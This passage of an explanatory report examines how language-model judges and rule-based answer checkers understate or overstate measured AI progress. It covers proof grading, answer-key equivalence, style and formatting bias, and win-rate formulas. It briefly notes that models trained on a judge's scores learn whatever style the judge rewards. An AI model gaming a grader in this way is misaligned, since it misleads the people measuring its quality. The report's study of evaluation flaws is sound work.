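A drop in a judge's accuracy is not enough to determine whether it understates or overstates progress. When a judge picks the wrong answer from a pair, it may have undervalued the correct one or overvalued the incorrect one, and distinguishing these requires measuring p and q separately on single answers. Suppose a judge starts with p = 0.9 and q = 0.8, and the true score rises 20 points, from 40% for an older model to 60% for a newer one. On the newer model's answers, the average of p and q drops from 0.85 to 0.75. If the judge has become worse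 at recognizing correct answers, so that p is 0.7, the measured gain is 2 points. If it has become worse at catching errors, so that q is 0.6, the measured gain is 22 points.

### Proofs graded by models and by people

In most of these experiments, an answer counts as correct if its final number or letter matches the key. Many mathematical problems ask for a proof instead, which may have no final answer to compare. A computer can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, but somebody has to read a proof written in ordinary prose. Olympiad graders typically give each proof 0 to 7 points. Several research groups have had language models and human experts grade the same proofs, which gives the most direct measure of how far their grades differ.

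The olympiad studies of 2025 mostly found that models grade too generously. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) cites three of them, in which model graders often overestimated proofs and rewarded surface plausibility over rigor. But the generosity depends on the proof's quality. In *RefGrader* (2025), a grader given only the problem and the proof tended to add a few points to proofs that human graders had marked between 0 and 3, while its grades were closer to the human ones for proofs worth 5 or more.

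*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) measures this pattern. A grader with neither a reference solution nor a marking scheme (a list of the points each step earns) over-scored weak proofs (0 to 2 points) by 1.7 points on average. On strong proofs (5 to 7 points), it gave 0.8 points less than a grader that had both. If a newer model wrote strong proofs where an older one wrote weak ones, the grader without them would understate the improvement by roughly 2.5 points out of 7. Some of this is unavoidable because scores can't go below 0 or above 7, so any error on a proof at either limit narrows the measured gap.

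The individual disagreements resemble the two failures in the example about squares. Of the 20 cases in which the grades with and without the extra material differed most, 80% were proofs that were presented in a sophisticated way but had fundamental logical errors. Graders also marked some correct proofs too low because tiny steps lacked justification, or because the model had tried a wrong approach before finding a valid proof.

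Gonzalez and colleagues studied university mathematics instead of olympiad problems. Forty-eight experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading over 1,300 proofs by five models, and seven language-model judges then graded the same proofs. Both groups used rubrics that described what a proof needed for each score. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. The table gives results for three of the judges. The values of p for GPT-5.2 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick were calculated for this report from their pass rates and values of q.

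| Judge | Proofs passed | p | q | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.23 |

DeepSeek-V3 came closest to the experts' pass rate, partly because its wrong passes and wrong failures canceled out. It passed 40% of the proofs that the experts failed and failed 12% of those they passed, the highest share of any judge. If these error rates were the same for every solver, a real gain of 20 points would appear as about 11 points with GPT-5.2 Pro, 10 with DeepSeek-V3 and 5 with Llama 4 Maverick. If the judges miss more of the errors that stronger solvers make, as Zhou and colleagues found for other kinds of problems, the measured gain would be larger and could exceed the real one.

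The direction of the error also varied by field. In combinatorics, where several of the solvers did badly, Llama 4 Maverick gave scores 0.36 too high on a scale from 0 to 1, and Qwen 2.5 Max gave scores 0.30 too high. In complex analysis, where the solvers did very well, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3 gave scores about 0.15 too low. This looks like the olympiad pattern of generous grades for weak work and harsh grades for strong work. However, Gonzalez and colleagues say the grades in complex analysis were harsh because experts in that field accept proofs that leave standard steps implicit, but the judges did not.

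More detailed instructions did not help much. Gonzalez and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 Pro's scores had a correlation of 0.69 with the experts' scores when it used a general rubric, and 0.67 when it used one that penalized advanced theorems used without derivation. The experts had graded with the general rubric, so a judge that closely followed the stricter one might have agreed with them much less.

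A grader's averages over many proofs can look much more accurate than its single grades. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes an automatic grader for olympiad proofs. Its developers applied it to 840 solutions by 14 models, and each model's average grade correlated with the human average at 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones. This is good evidence that the grader ranks models correctly, but a judge with constant error rates could reach a correlation of 1 even if its scores rose by only a fifth of every real gain.

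### Whether newer judges have closed the gap

By late 2026, newer judges had narrowed the gap in some settings but not closed it. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 48 proofs made by inserting errors into correct solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. It measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, a statistic that penalizes large disagreements more heavily and equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Two human experts reached 0.76. With a reference solution and a marking scheme, every model stayed below 0.70, even when its most frequent grade from 16 attempts was used. Without that material, the best model reached 0.53.

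Models differed in whether they graded too generously or too harshly. When given the reference solution and marking scheme and grading each proof once, three recent models were too generous on the seven-point scale: Gemini 3 Pro by an average of 1.35 points, Qwen3.5-27B by 1.73 and Kimi K2.5 by 2.24. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was too harsh by 0.69 points. The direction of the error could also change with the material a model was given. On a larger set of proofs with machine-inserted errors, Qwen3.5-27B, answering without a reasoning phase, gave 1.5 points too many with the reference solution and marking scheme and 3.4 too few without them.

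These proofs are a demanding test because each is a sound solution with a planted flaw, which resembles the well-hidden errors of strong models. The planted flaws may still differ from the errors that models make on their own. Ospanov and colleagues report judging error averaged over proofs of all qualities, so their figures do not show how it changes as proofs get better.

A different grading procedure removed much of the average error. The researchers had each model write a justification for every possible grade from 0 to 7 and then repeatedly rate how fair those justifications were. With this method, Gemini 3 Pro's average error fell from 1.35 points to 0.34, and its agreement with the experts rose from 0.45 to 0.63. Kimi K2.5's average error fell to 0.20 points, but its agreement was still only 0.35, so its grades for individual proofs remained unreliable. The method requires a reference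 solution.

Paying for a stronger judge may bring little benefit when the judge has a reference proof and only needs to pass or fail the solution. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) compared three cheap models with Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 200 olympiad solutions. Two of the three cheap models agreed with the human verdicts about as often as the expensive ones did, and cost between a hundredth and a quarter as much.

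On the full set of 1,000 solutions, the kinds of errors the three cheap judges made depended on how Grayzel combined their verdicts. A majority vote accepted 91.2% of the solutions that people had passed. When Grayzel required all three judges to pass a solution, fewer bad ones got through, but people had still failed about one in seven of the solutions that all three passed.

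## Judging correctness against an answer key

A judge with an answer key doesn't have to solve the problem, but it still has to find the final answer in the model's response and decide whether that answer means the same as the key. Rule-based checking programs do the same two jobs with fixed rules instead of a language model.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies. It reports that the method used to extract the answer from a model's response can by itself shift scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, by up to 10 percentage points.

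Deciding whether an answer is equivalent to the key can take some reasoning. *Omni-MATH* (Gao, Song and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark of 4,428 olympiad-level problems and gives an example in which the key is m ≠ 1 and the model answers m ≥ 2. These match only because the problem asks for positive integers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows a rule-based checker rejecting 45° because the key has π/4.

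Sometimes the judge would need to prove a small theorem. In a case that Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) describe in *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge*, the two expressions to compare are

⌈n(n + 1)/3⌉ and Σ min(n + 1 − i, 2i − 1), summed over i from 1 to n.

The first expression is n(n + 1)/3 rounded up. For n = 4, it is 20/3 rounded up, or 7, and the sum is 1 + 3 + 2 + 1, which is also 7. Trying a few values like this suggests that the expressions are equal but doesn't prove it. Two mathematicians worked out a proof with the help of several language models.

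### Two judges, one set of answers

Ballon and colleagues first cleaned up the benchmark. A mathematician read all 4,428 problems, edited 647 and excluded 247. Most of the excluded problems asked for a proof or an estimate, or came with an image, so a judge could not fairly grade them against a short answer key. Five leading models of late 2025 then answered the other 4,181. Two judges graded the same answers: Omni-Judge, a small model that Gao and colleagues released with the benchmark in 2024, and GPT-5 mini, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

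| Model | Score from GPT-5 mini | Score from Omni-Judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.9% | 83.4% | −6.5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 86.9% | 87.0% | +0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 84.5% | 83.5% | −1.1 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 83.0% | 77.5% | −5.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 74.9% | −4.4 |

Gemini 3 Pro ranked first when GPT-5 mini graded the answers and third when Omni-Judge did. For every model, the judges' scores differed most on the hardest quarter of the problems.

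Two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 GPT-5 answers on which the judges disagreed to find out which judge was right. In 14 cases the dataset was at fault, usually because the answer key was wrong or incomplete. Excluding those cases, Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the disagreements they examined. Its errors were usually in judging whether answers were equivalent, and in one case it treated two equal fractions as different. It extracted the wrong answer only twice.

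The 96.4% figure applies only to disagreements. The judges gave the same verdict on 92% of GPT-5's answers, and the mathematicians did not check whether those shared verdicts were correct.

### How a plateau appears early

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Google released Gemini 3 Pro that November. With GPT-5 mini as the judge, Gemini 3 Pro scored 5.4 points higher than GPT-5. With Omni-Judge, both scored 83%, so anyone relying on it to compare the two would have concluded that progress had stalled with a sixth of the problems unsolved. But Omni-Judge did not always show a smaller gain. Kimi K2 Thinking, also released in November, led GPT-5 by 3.5 points under Omni-Judge and 2.3 points under GPT-5 mini.

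*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) calls a benchmark saturated if the top models' scores are statistically alike and close to the maximum score. If the scores are alike but well below the maximum, the benchmark is only stagnated, and grading errors are one possible reason. When Omni-Judge grades answers from GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the two models' scores look like stagnation, but when GPT-5 mini grades the same answers, their scores are clearly different.

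Measured scores can plateau below 100% because a model that gets everything right scores only p, the share of correct answers that the judge accepts. If a judge rejects 7% of correct answers, a perfect model scores 93%. The curve levels off even earlier if the problems that only newer models solve have answers that are harder to compare with the key, because p then falls. In a sample of 200 Omni-MATH problems, Gao and colleagues found that about a quarter had answers such as functions, sets of formulas or free text, which are difficult to check by rule.

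Errors in the key lower the ceiling further, even for a judge that follows the key perfectly. One problem asks for all pairs of positive integers m and n such that mn − 1 divides m² + n². The key lists only (2,1), (3,1), (1,2) and (1,3), but (9,2) also works because 17 divides 85. GPT-5 gave a complete description of the solutions, and GPT-5 mini, the judge, marked it wrong because its instructions were to treat the key as correct. A weaker model that found only those four pairs would have earned the point.

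The 247 problems that Ballon and colleagues set aside have a similar effect on anyone still using the original benchmark. Of the 61 that came with an image, GPT-5 correctly replied to 28 that it lacked the information to solve them. GPT-5 mini marked all 28 replies wrong, and Omni-Judge marked 27 wrong. On another problem, GPT-5 gave an estimate worth 18.44 points out of 20 under the contest's rules, but Omni-Judge gave it no credit.

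This is good evidence that an outdated judge can hide a real gain, but weaker evidence about the judges that benchmarks use today. On the 4,181 cleaned problems, the mathematicians checked only GPT-5's answers, on which the two judges' scores differed by one point, and not Gemini 3 Pro's, on which they differed by 6.5 points. GPT-5 mini is probably the more accurate judge of Gemini 3 Pro's answers too, but its errors could differ from model to model.

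Omni-Judge had also looked adequate when it was new. Gao and colleagues found that it agreed with human graders on only 86 of 100 answers, compared with 98 for GPT-4o, but both judges ranked the models of 2024 in the same order.

### Rules reject, models tend to accept

Gupta and Joshi compile error rates from many checkers that compare answers with a key. Rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, while language-model judges err more often by accepting wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi's clearest comparison comes from MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark.

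| Checker | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 10.4% | 0% | 0.90 |
| Language-model judge | 16.2% | 33.6% | 0.50 |

If these rates stayed constant, a real gain of 10 points would appear as 9 points with the rules and 5 with the more lenient judge.

Rule-based checkers do much worse when answers take more varied forms. On general science questions, the three that Huang and colleagues tested accepted only 35% to 58% of correct answers. The researchers also found direct evidence that such checkers understate improvement between models. One widely used checker accepted an average of 92% of the correct answers from two reasoning models, well below its rate for two weaker models. Huang and colleagues attribute this gap to complex problems that only the stronger models could solve.

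*TinyV* (2025) lists differences in language, formatting and notation as the most common reasons that checkers reject correct answers. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote correct answers in ways that could not change their meaning. Four checker configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. For one configuration, 93% of the failures came from spaces and punctuation, such as a period after the answer. A new model could therefore lose points just by ending its answers with a period.

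Rules can also accept wrong answers. One of Xin's checkers allowed a relative error of 0.01%, so it accepted any answer that was off by one if the key was at least 10,000, but not if the key was smaller. For example, it accepted 10,001 when the key was 10,000.

Language-model judges can also err towards rejecting answers. Gupta and Joshi mention that AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score mathematical answers, accepted 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones. They conclude that the direction of a checker's errors depends more on what it tests and who built it than on whether it uses rules or a model.

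### Why Omni-Judge lowered the scores

Omni-Judge is a language model, yet it gave four of the five models lower scores than GPT-5 mini did. The published totals imply that Omni-Judge rejected about 191 of the GPT-5 answers that GPT-5 mini accepted, and accepted about 147 that GPT-5 mini rejected. If GPT-5 mini's verdicts are correct, Omni-Judge rejected 5% of GPT-5's correct answers and accepted 23% of its wrong ones. It was lenient, much like the judge on MATH-500, but it still lowered GPT-5's score, mostly because GPT-5 gave more than five times as many correct answers as wrong ones. The MATH-500 judge would likewise lower the score of any model with a true score above about 67%.

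If Omni-Judge had made errors at the same rates as on GPT-5's answers, it would have lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score by 2.6 points and DeepSeek's by less than 1 point. It actually lowered them by 6.5 and 5.5 points. Assuming again that GPT-5 mini was right, Omni-Judge must have rejected a larger share of these two models' correct answers than of GPT-5's.

Nobody has tested why, but the cause may be how Gao and colleagues trained Omni-Judge. They trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to imitate GPT-4o's verdicts on answers from five models. Those models got an average of 39% of the problems right, so about six in ten of the verdicts were rejections. A judge trained this way may reject an answer when it can't tell whether two expressions are equal. Another possible cause is that some long solutions didn't fit within the 4,096 tokens (word fragments) that Ballon and colleagues allowed Omni-Judge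 for input and output combined.

Other small judges given an answer key have erred in the same direction. Huang and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B grade a strong reasoning model's answers to the hardest of their four problem sets. For every 100 correct answers, Qwen rejected 12 and accepted about two wrong answers.

### Changing the checker partway through

Benchmark operators often replace rule-based grading with a model judge when they notice that the rules reject correct answers. If they don't regrade the older models, the resulting rise in scores looks like progress. Gao and colleagues graded one set of answers from OpenAI's o1-mini both ways. The rules accepted 2,119 of 4,428 answers (47.9%), and GPT-4o accepted 2,598 (58.7%). Switching to GPT-4o would have raised the score by almost 11 percentage points without any change in the model.

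Switching grading methods can also change the slope of measured progress. The next table applies the MATH-500 error rates to four successive models, each 10 points better than the last. Rules grade the first two models, and the judge grades the other two.

| Model | True score | Checker | Measured score | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | Rules | 35.8% | |
| Second | 50% | Rules | 44.8% | 9.0 |
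| Third | 60% | Judge | 63.7% | 18.9 |
| Fourth | 70% | Judge | 68.7% | 5.0 |

Progress is steady, but the chart shows a breakthrough followed by a slowdown. The same switch from the rules to this judge would have the opposite effect for models with true scores above about 85%. The judge gives those models lower scores than the rules do, so the switch would hide part of a real gain or even make it look like a loss.

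Huang and colleagues tested a compromise in which a model judges only the answers that the rules reject. On the hardest problem set, their best judge raised the share of correct answers accepted from 88% to 98%, and 98% of the accepted answers were correct. Adding the judge can never lower the tested model's score, because every answer that the rules accept still counts.

Regrading the older models' stored answers with the combined checker removes the artificial jump. The regraded curve may still be steeper than the original because the rules had wrongly rejected more of the stronger models' answers. The extra steepness reflects real progress as long as the model judge rarely accepts wrong answers. This is harder to ensure when developers train a model to satisfy the judge.

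## Comparing open-ended answers: quality and style

A request for business advice, a short story or a research idea has no single right answer, so evaluators usually have a judge pick the better of two replies or grade each reply on a scale. The error rates p and q don't apply to a win rate, so we need a formula that separates the judge's sensitivity to quality from its bias toward particular styles.

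### A formula for win rates

Suppose a judge compares answers from an older and a newer model. The logistic function, which also underlies Elo ratings, gives a simple model of how often the judge picks the newer one:

win rate = 1 / (1 + e^−(βΔQ + γΔS)).

ΔQ is how much better the newer model's answers actually are, and ΔS is how much more they use a style the judge favors, such as headings and bullet points. The weights β and γ measure how strongly the judge's ratings respond to quality and to that style, respectively. Each unit of βΔQ + γΔS corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

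If the newer model's answer is better in 90% of pairs, its odds of winning should be 9 to 1, and ΔQ is the natural logarithm of 9, or 2.20. A perfect judge has β = 1 and γ = 0, so it reports a win rate of 90%, a lead of 382 Elo points. If the judge instead picks the better answer only 75% of the time, the newer model wins 67.5% of all comparisons with the better answer (0.90 × 0.75) and another 2.5% with the worse one (0.10 × 0.25). Its measured win rate is 70%, a lead of 147 points. β is therefore about 0.39, and the judge understates the real lead by more than 60%. With this judge, a model whose answers were always better would lead by only 191 points.

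A style advantage can raise the win rate from 70% back to 90%. This requires a γΔS of 1.35, which means the judge would pick the favored style in 79% of pairs with equally good content. (If the same advantage is applied within each pair instead of to the overall win rate, the result is 88%.) A judge that is wrong in a quarter of its comparisons can therefore report nearly the right win rate, so a plausible win rate is not evidence that the judge recognized quality.

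A judge's preference for a style affects a trend only if models' use of that style changes. When both models use headings equally often, ΔS is zero, so γ has no effect. In the next table, the judge with β = 0.39 compares four successive models, each truly better than the one before in 90% of pairs.

| Step | Real gain (Elo) | Style advantage (γΔS) | Measured gain (Elo) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First to second model | 382 | +1.35 | 382 |
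| Second to third | 382 | 0 | 147 |
| Third to fourth | 382 | −0.85 | 0 |

The second model adopts the favored style, the third keeps it, and the fourth partly drops it, perhaps because its developer wanted shorter answers. Progress is steady, but the chart shows a large gain, then a smaller one, then none. Adopting a given style raises scores only once, so this overstatement tends to come early and then stop, while a low β keeps flattening the curve. Developers can prolong the overstatement by training models on a judge's scores, which teaches them whatever style the judge rewards.

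### Small differences in quality

The formula treats β as fixed, but judges are less reliable when two answers are close in quality. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test called SAGE, in which 13 models compared six answers to each of 650 questions. The judges saw every pair in both orders and could declare a tie. A judge that prefers an answer in one order should also prefer it in the other.

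In the easy version, six models of very different strength, from Gemini 2.5 Pro down to a Llama model with one billion parameters, wrote the answers. In the hard version, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six answers. The table shows the share of pairs on which the two verdicts conflicted.

| Judge | Answers from six different models | Answers from one model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
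| Qwen3-235B | 9.8% | 33.1% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |
| Human annotators | 14.5% | 33.2% |

A common rule counts a conflicting pair as a tie, which gives each model half a win and pulls the win rate toward 50%. If this is the judge's only fault and the conflicts fall evenly across the pairs, a real lead of 382 points would appear as 332 at Gemini 2.5 Pro's conflict rate for the easy version. For the hard version, it would appear as 241 at Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate and 169 at GPT-5 Chat's. A leaderboard that compares each new model with a close rival would therefore lose more of the real gain than one that compares it with a much weaker model.

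These figures may exaggerate the problem. Six answers from one model may not differ in quality, in which case conflicting verdicts lose no information. Answers from two successive leading models probably differ more than those in the hard version and less than those in the easy one. People also had trouble, but Feng and colleagues gave the two orders to different annotators, so the human figures include disagreement between people. The test can also make a judge look better than it is, because a judge that always chose the longer answer would never contradict itself.

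Feng and colleagues think that judges apply different standards to different pairs, for example by valuing detail in one comparison and brevity in the next. When they had a judge write one rubric per question and use it for every pair, the rate of conflicting verdicts fell by 16%. Verdicts also depend on whether the judge scores two answers separately or compares them directly. GPT-5 Chat's results from these two formats agreed 78% of the time in the easy version and 42% in the hard one, so a benchmark that switched formats could change its curve even if the models stayed the same.

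### Improvements that the judge could not have made

A judge can be consistent without being accurate, and accuracy is hard to measure when nobody knows which answer is better. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) got around this by planting errors. They took answers by OpenAI's o3 to 500 difficult requests, mostly about software, mathematics and logic, and had a model insert one mistake into each. In one example, the model removed the condition from a database command, so that it deleted every user instead of only inactive ones.

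Another model then revised the flawed answer twice, once with a short remark from a simulated user explaining the mistake and once without. The researchers selected the cases in which only the revision made with the remark fixed the mistake, so a good judge should prefer that revision. Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred it in 81% of cases when the small Qwen3-8B wrote both revisions, but in only 55% when the stronger Gemini 3 Flash wrote them. The mistakes that Gemini 3 Flash can't fix without the remark are presumably harder, and the judge had more trouble with them too.

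To test this directly, Don-Yehiya and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash judge Qwen's revisions. Gemini picked the right one in 87.7% of cases where it had been able to fix the mistake unaided, and in 72.2% of cases where it had needed the remark. At those accuracies, a real lead of 382 Elo points would appear as about 243 points in the first case and 129 in the second. The judge thus understates an improvement more when it could not have made that improvement itself, and a model that overtakes its judge will make many such improvements.

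The judge could detect most of these mistakes when the answers differed in no other way. It preferred o3's original answer to the flawed copy 97% to 99% of the time. The revisions, however, differed in many other ways. Those made without the remark contained more changes to tone, concision and formatting, while those made with it contained more changes to facts, completeness and logic. Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the judge often preferred the more polished revision to the corrected one. In the formula, γΔS outweighed a quality difference that the judge could detect.

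Results were worse on real conversations, where the judge preferred the revision that had dealt with the user's complaint in 34% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 54% for Qwen. These figures are less trustworthy because a model decided which revisions had dealt with the complaint, and its decisions agreed only weakly with a human check (kappa of 0.24, against 0.81 for the planted mistakes).

Removing style differences does not always let judges identify the better answer, because models' natural mistakes can be harder to spot than planted ones. For *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o answer hard questions several times and paired a correct answer with an incorrect one, so that the style was nearly the same. Many strong judges of that year, including GPT-4o, did only slightly better than guessing.

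### Reluctance to award top grades

A judge that grades each answer on a scale can miss improvements near the top. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared judges with human raters on seven sets of work graded by levels. The largest gap was on ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by learners of English. Human raters put 36.3% of the grades at levels 4 and 5. Three language-model judges each put at most 4.2% there, as did Jev, a classifier that returns a probability for each permitted grade instead of writing text. One of the three language models was GPT-5.6 Luna, which Artificial Analysis also uses as a grader.

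Harsh grading understates progress only if it is harsher on better work. Suppose a judge gives a 3 to work worth 3 or 4, and a 4 to work worth 5. Half of an older model's answers are worth 3 and half are worth 4, while half of a newer model's are worth 4 and half are worth 5. The average grade should rise from 3.5 to 4.5, but the judge's average rises only from 3.0 to 3.5.

Some of the harshness that Rao and Callison-Burch found looks uniform within each criterion. The judges fell furthest short of human accuracy on the criteria they graded most harshly, and this link disappeared once the researchers shifted the grades on each criterion by a constant amount. The researchers list a reluctance to give top levels as one of several possible causes. The judges may also have read the level descriptions too literally, or the human raters may have followed conventions missing from the judges' instructions.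 The human share of high grades also depends on rounding, because nearly half of the average human grades on ELLIPSE fell halfway between two levels and the researchers rounded them up.

Perplexity's Decider, another classifier, was a partial exception. When it chose among labeled grades, it put 10.7% of the ELLIPSE grades at levels 4 and 5. When it estimated an average level instead, it matched the human grade 51.0% of the time, about as often as one human rater matched the others (51.4%). So a judge need not have a low ceiling, but adding more language models to a panel may not raise it, because the judges agreed with one another more than with the human raters on all seven sets.

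### Style with the content held fixed

Concern about style grew in 2024, when small models began to score surprisingly well on benchmarks that used judges. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) examined a benchmark that ranked a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters above GPT-4. Four judges rated each model's answers overall and on style, correctness, completeness, safety and conciseness. The overall rating had an average correlation of 0.999 with the style rating and 0.88 with the correctness rating. These correlations alone are weak evidence that the judges favoured style over correctness, since better models may also write better.

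In their second, more informative experiment, they altered all of the small model's answers in one way at a time and measured how far its score fell. The score fell by 13% when they changed an important fact in each answer, by 63% when they shortened the answers, and by 96% when they made the tone sarcastic. The alterations differed in size, because sarcasm affected every sentence and the factual error affected only one claim per answer. Still, a newer model with far fewer factual errors would have gained little on this benchmark.

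Benchmark designers first corrected for length, the easiest part of style to measure. In 2024, Dubois and colleagues introduced the length-controlled win rate (cited in Soumik, 2026, *Judging the Judges*). This method estimates how strongly a judge favors longer answers, then calculates the win rate a model would have if its answers were as long as its opponent's. In the formula, this removes the part of γΔS that comes from length.

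The correction for length can also understate a newer model's progress, when its answers are longer because they cover more. Soumik tested five judges on padded answers, which averaged 2.8 times the length of the originals but added no new facts, and on thorough answers cut to about 40% of their length. Three judges tended to prefer the padded answers to the originals. All five preferred the complete answers to the cut ones, in 88% to 100% of cases.

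Judges can also be biased when the answers are equally long. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) studies judges that compare two answers to a question about a picture. In one example, the question was what a park is called. The correct answer was that the picture doesn't show the name. The other answer was an invented name, supposedly carved on a bench. The judge chose the invented name, although the same model answered correctly when asked the question directly.

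Zou and colleagues sorted the pairs by whether people preferred the more informative answer, meaning the one with more detail and explanation. GPT-4o's accuracy was 59 percentage points lower when people preferred the less informative answer, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's was 41 points lower. After the researchers equalized the lengths, the gaps were still 45 and 34 points. Removing the picture lowered GPT-4o's accuracy only from 66.5% to 65.5%, so it had been judging mostly from the text. If newer models give more detail, such a judge's scores will show progress whether or not the detail is true.

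Formatting had an even larger effect than length in Soumik's tests. Each of 50 pairs gave the same content once in plain prose and once in markdown, which adds headings, bold type and lists. The judges saw each pair in both orders. Each score in the table is the share of comparisons in which the judge preferred the markdown or padded answer, minus the share in which it preferred the other answer. A score of 0 means no overall preference, and +1 means the judge always chose the markdown or padded answer.

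| Judge | Markdown over plain prose | Padded over original |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

The style advantage of 1.35 in the worked example corresponds to a score of +0.59. Three of the five judges favored markdown by more than that, enough to restore the missing 235 Elo points if an older model wrote plain prose and a newer one wrote markdown. This case is extreme, since most chat models have used markdown for years. A smaller change in formatting would have a smaller effect, and the same change might too if the two answers also differed in content.

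### Research ideas in plain and grand language

Wording can sway a judge, just as formatting can. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) took 600 scientific ideas from conference papers and had a model rewrite each in several ways. Some rewrites were meant to change only the style, for example by adding sweeping visions, stressing novelty or sounding more certain. Others changed the substance by removing supporting detail, introducing a logical flaw or adding useful information. Two annotators checked a sample of the rewrites meant to change only the style and found that about 93% kept the substance and about 90% kept the quality.

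Four general-purpose models scored the ideas for novelty, feasibility, significance, rigor and clarity. Changes of style alone shifted the average score by 0.57 points. The largest shift was 1.19 points for clarity, which wording should affect. But feasibility also shifted by 0.70 points, even though rewording an experiment doesn't make it easier to carry out. Ji and colleagues averaged the size of the shifts regardless of direction, so the figures show that style affects scores but not that grand language raises them.

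Their comparisons of strong and weak ideas are more direct evidence that the judges are not very sensitive to quality. The judges gave the version with better substance a higher score in only 50% of pairs, and in 55% when the better idea was in plain language and the weaker one was packaged persuasively. Ji and colleagues counted equal scores as failures, so these rates are not quite the same as guessing. The judges also varied widely. Without any background literature, Qwen3.5-4B recognized the better substance in 86% of pairs and Llama 3.1 8B in 2%.

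Rewriting all the ideas in the same style can still change their ranking. Ji and colleagues ranked the 600 ideas as written in plain language, then ranked them again after rewriting them all in another style. On average, 4.6% of the top five and 15.9% of the top thirty changed. In the simple formula, a change that affects every answer equally cancels out. Here the same rewrite helped some ideas more than others, though some of the reordering may be noise in the scores.

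Telling the judges to watch for style did little. It helped more to have a small trained model give them a description of each idea's style and a warning not to reward it. The judges then scored the stronger idea in a plain style above the weaker idea in a persuasive style in 90% of pairs, up from 55%, but the average shift caused by style fell only from 0.57 to 0.50 points. In the formula, most of the benefit came from a higher β, not a lower γ.

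### Clear formatting as part of quality

Defenders of judges can reply that style sometimes makes an answer more useful. A reader who wants to install a program will find numbered steps easier to follow than a long paragraph, so a model that learns to write numbered steps has improved. Part of the formula's ΔS would then belong in ΔQ, and removing that part would understate progress.

Soumik's results by topic partly support this reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 always chose markdown for mathematics, where structure plausibly helps. But in creative writing, Claude had no preference and GPT-4o leaned toward plain prose.

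The size of the preference is harder to defend. Soumik and a volunteer read 30 of the pairs, with the two versions in random order, and chose markdown 57% of the time. On the same pairs, GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time and the other four judges between 73% and 97%. If the human rate reflects the real value of the formatting, a model that switched from plain prose to markdown should gain about 49 Elo points against an otherwise equal opponent. GPT-4o would give it about 21, and the other four judges between 173 and 604.

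With only 60 human verdicts, the true human rate could easily lie between about 44% and 70%. The judge at 73% may therefore be close to the human rate, but the one at 97% is almost certainly above it. The two readers agreed with each other on just 53% of the pairs, which suggests that the choice between the formats was often a matter of taste. Readers' preferences are also an imperfect measure of quality, because people may like formatting that doesn't help them. A better test would measure whether the formatting helps them understand or use the answer.

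### Medical advice, translations and stories

Comparisons with human readers of professional and literary work show how much a judge's sensitivity depends on the task. On HealthBench, whose rubrics specify what to look for, Rao and Callison-Burch's three language-model judges matched the majority of human raters on 70% to 80% of verdicts. Judges of literary work have much less guidance.

Literary translation also needs readers with literary training who know both languages, and they are scarce. *Better Literary Translation* (2026) therefore compares four language-model judges with one another instead of with experts. They agreed on 88.9% of comparisons between translation systems. Agreement on single passages was much lower, with a Kendall's τ between 0.36 and 0.62, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is identical ordering. This means the judges ordered roughly 68% to 81% of pairs alike. Averaging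 over many passages makes a ranking more stable but preserves any taste the judges share, so their agreement can't establish that a translation is good.

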